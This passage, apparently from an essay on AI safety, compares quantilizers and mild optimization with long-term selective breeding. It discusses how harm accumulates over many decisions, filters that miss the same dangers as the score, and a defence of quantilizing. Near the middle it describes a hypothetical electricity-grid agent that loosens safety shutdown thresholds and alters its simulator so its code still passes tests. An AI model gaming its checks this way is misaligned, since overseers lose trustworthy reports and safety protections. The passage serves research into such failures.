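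Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system is scored only on revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources toward them, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. If it continues until variety and well-being reach zero, the total falls to about 14. Taking smaller steps doesn't change these totals. The system has to stop at the right point, or the designers have to change the score along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the score at intervals can keep the outcome good, much as dairy breeders stopped the genetic decline in fertility by changing their goal.

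### Quantilizing over many decisions

An AI agent that makes thousands of decisions raises the same problem as a breeding programme that runs for many generations. If the harm from each decision is independent and adds up, it does not compound. Quantilizing each decision at q = 10% then keeps the harm from each one, and so the total, within ten times the base level.

Harm that requires several decisions together is different because the risk depends on whether the agent quantilizes each decision separately or the whole plan at once. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent takes a risky step three times in a row, and the step has a 1% chance each time under the base distribution. The chance of disaster under that distribution is one in a million. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately at 10%, it may take the risky step up to 10% of the time, so the chance of disaster can rise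 to one in 1,000. If it instead quantilizes once over complete three-step plans, the chance is at most one in 100,000.

Quantilizing over whole plans therefore limits the total amount of selection. To get the same protection by quantilizing each decision separately, an agent would have to select much more weakly at each step. With three decisions, it would have to keep the top 46% of options each time. With 1,000 decisions, it could discard only about 0.23% each time.

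The number of complete plans becomes too large to list, so theorists have developed a version for agents that move between a known set of situations. The agent maximizes its score minus a penalty that depends on the largest factor by which it makes any situation more common than a trusted policy would. If the amount of harm in each situation is fixed, this penalty limits expected harm over the whole run. A computer can also find the best policy reasonably fast. But the penalty does not cover harm that depends on the order of events, unless the designer includes the relevant history in the description of each situation. The designer also needs a trusted policy and an accurate model of how the agent's actions change its surroundings.

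### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that the base distribution stays fixed for Taylor's quantilizer but changes every generation for a breeder. Long selection experiments are therefore a far better test of repeated training than of a single choice by a quantilizer.

The harm from breeding also usually grew gradually, whereas much of the worry about AI systems concerns actions that are very rare in ordinary behaviour and extremely harmful. For 40 years, each extra 1,000 kg of milk in Holsteins came with about the same delay in conceiving. Even where harm accelerated, as in some fly lines, it usually did so gradually. Lethal genes are the nearest equivalent in breeding to these rare, extreme actions, but each one kills only the animals that inherit two copies, while an AI system's worst action could affect many people at once.

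Breeding may also make selection look safer than it is in AI, because natural selection removes some of the worst animals. In Falconer's line F, many of the heaviest mice were infertile and left no descendants despite their high scores. Nothing similar removes a harmful AI output that scores well unless developers add an independent check. Khattar and colleagues tested a filter that discarded every movement the flawed simulator predicted would be unsafe. With noise in the object positions, the number of decisions at which an unsafe movement passed the filter rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75, because the filter missed the same dangers as the score.

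A capable AI agent might work out how its developers measure success and plan around that measure. Genes cannot do this, although some spread by distorting inheritance, as certain fly chromosomes do. Marklund and colleagues imagine that their electricity grid agent maximizes a score based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. If such behaviour were already common in the base distribution, quantilizing would offer little protection against it.

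Other differences make AI easier to manage. Best-of-n leaves the original model unchanged, so it causes nothing like inbreeding. But that removes one of the better arguments for gentle selection, which is that it limits inbreeding by keeping more parents when the number of animals scored is fixed. Developers can also store an exact copy of the original model and return to it. Few breeding programmes have kept an unselected line, and reversing selection does not always restore fertility. A total limit is therefore more practical in AI, because the original model remains available for comparison.

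### A defence of mild optimization

A defender of quantilizers could accept nearly all the breeding evidence and still support the proposal. The herds and flies that deteriorated under gentle selection had moved far from their founders over many generations. A quantilizer with a fixed base distribution cannot accumulate change in this way, so it already has the kind of limit on total change that the breeding evidence supports.

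The defender could add that breeding mostly tests the wrong kind of harm. Gentle selection doesn't help when a cost rises in proportion to the gain, but quantilizers are meant to guard against rare disasters at the top of the ranking, where the strength of each choice matters a lot. Lethal genes that make carriers less fertile are similar, because gentle enough selection keeps them rare.

This defence is convincing for a single choice from options that people have good reason to trust. It is much weaker if developers train each model on selected outputs of the last one and treat the result as the new base, because ten gentle rounds can then do the same harm as three strong ones. Keeping the original base avoids this, but limits the system to things the original model would at least occasionally do. That limit is acceptable if the original model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and someone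 can recognize a good solution. For a problem it would solve once in a billion attempts, q would have to be so small that a one-in-a-billion disaster could become almost certain without exceeding the bound.
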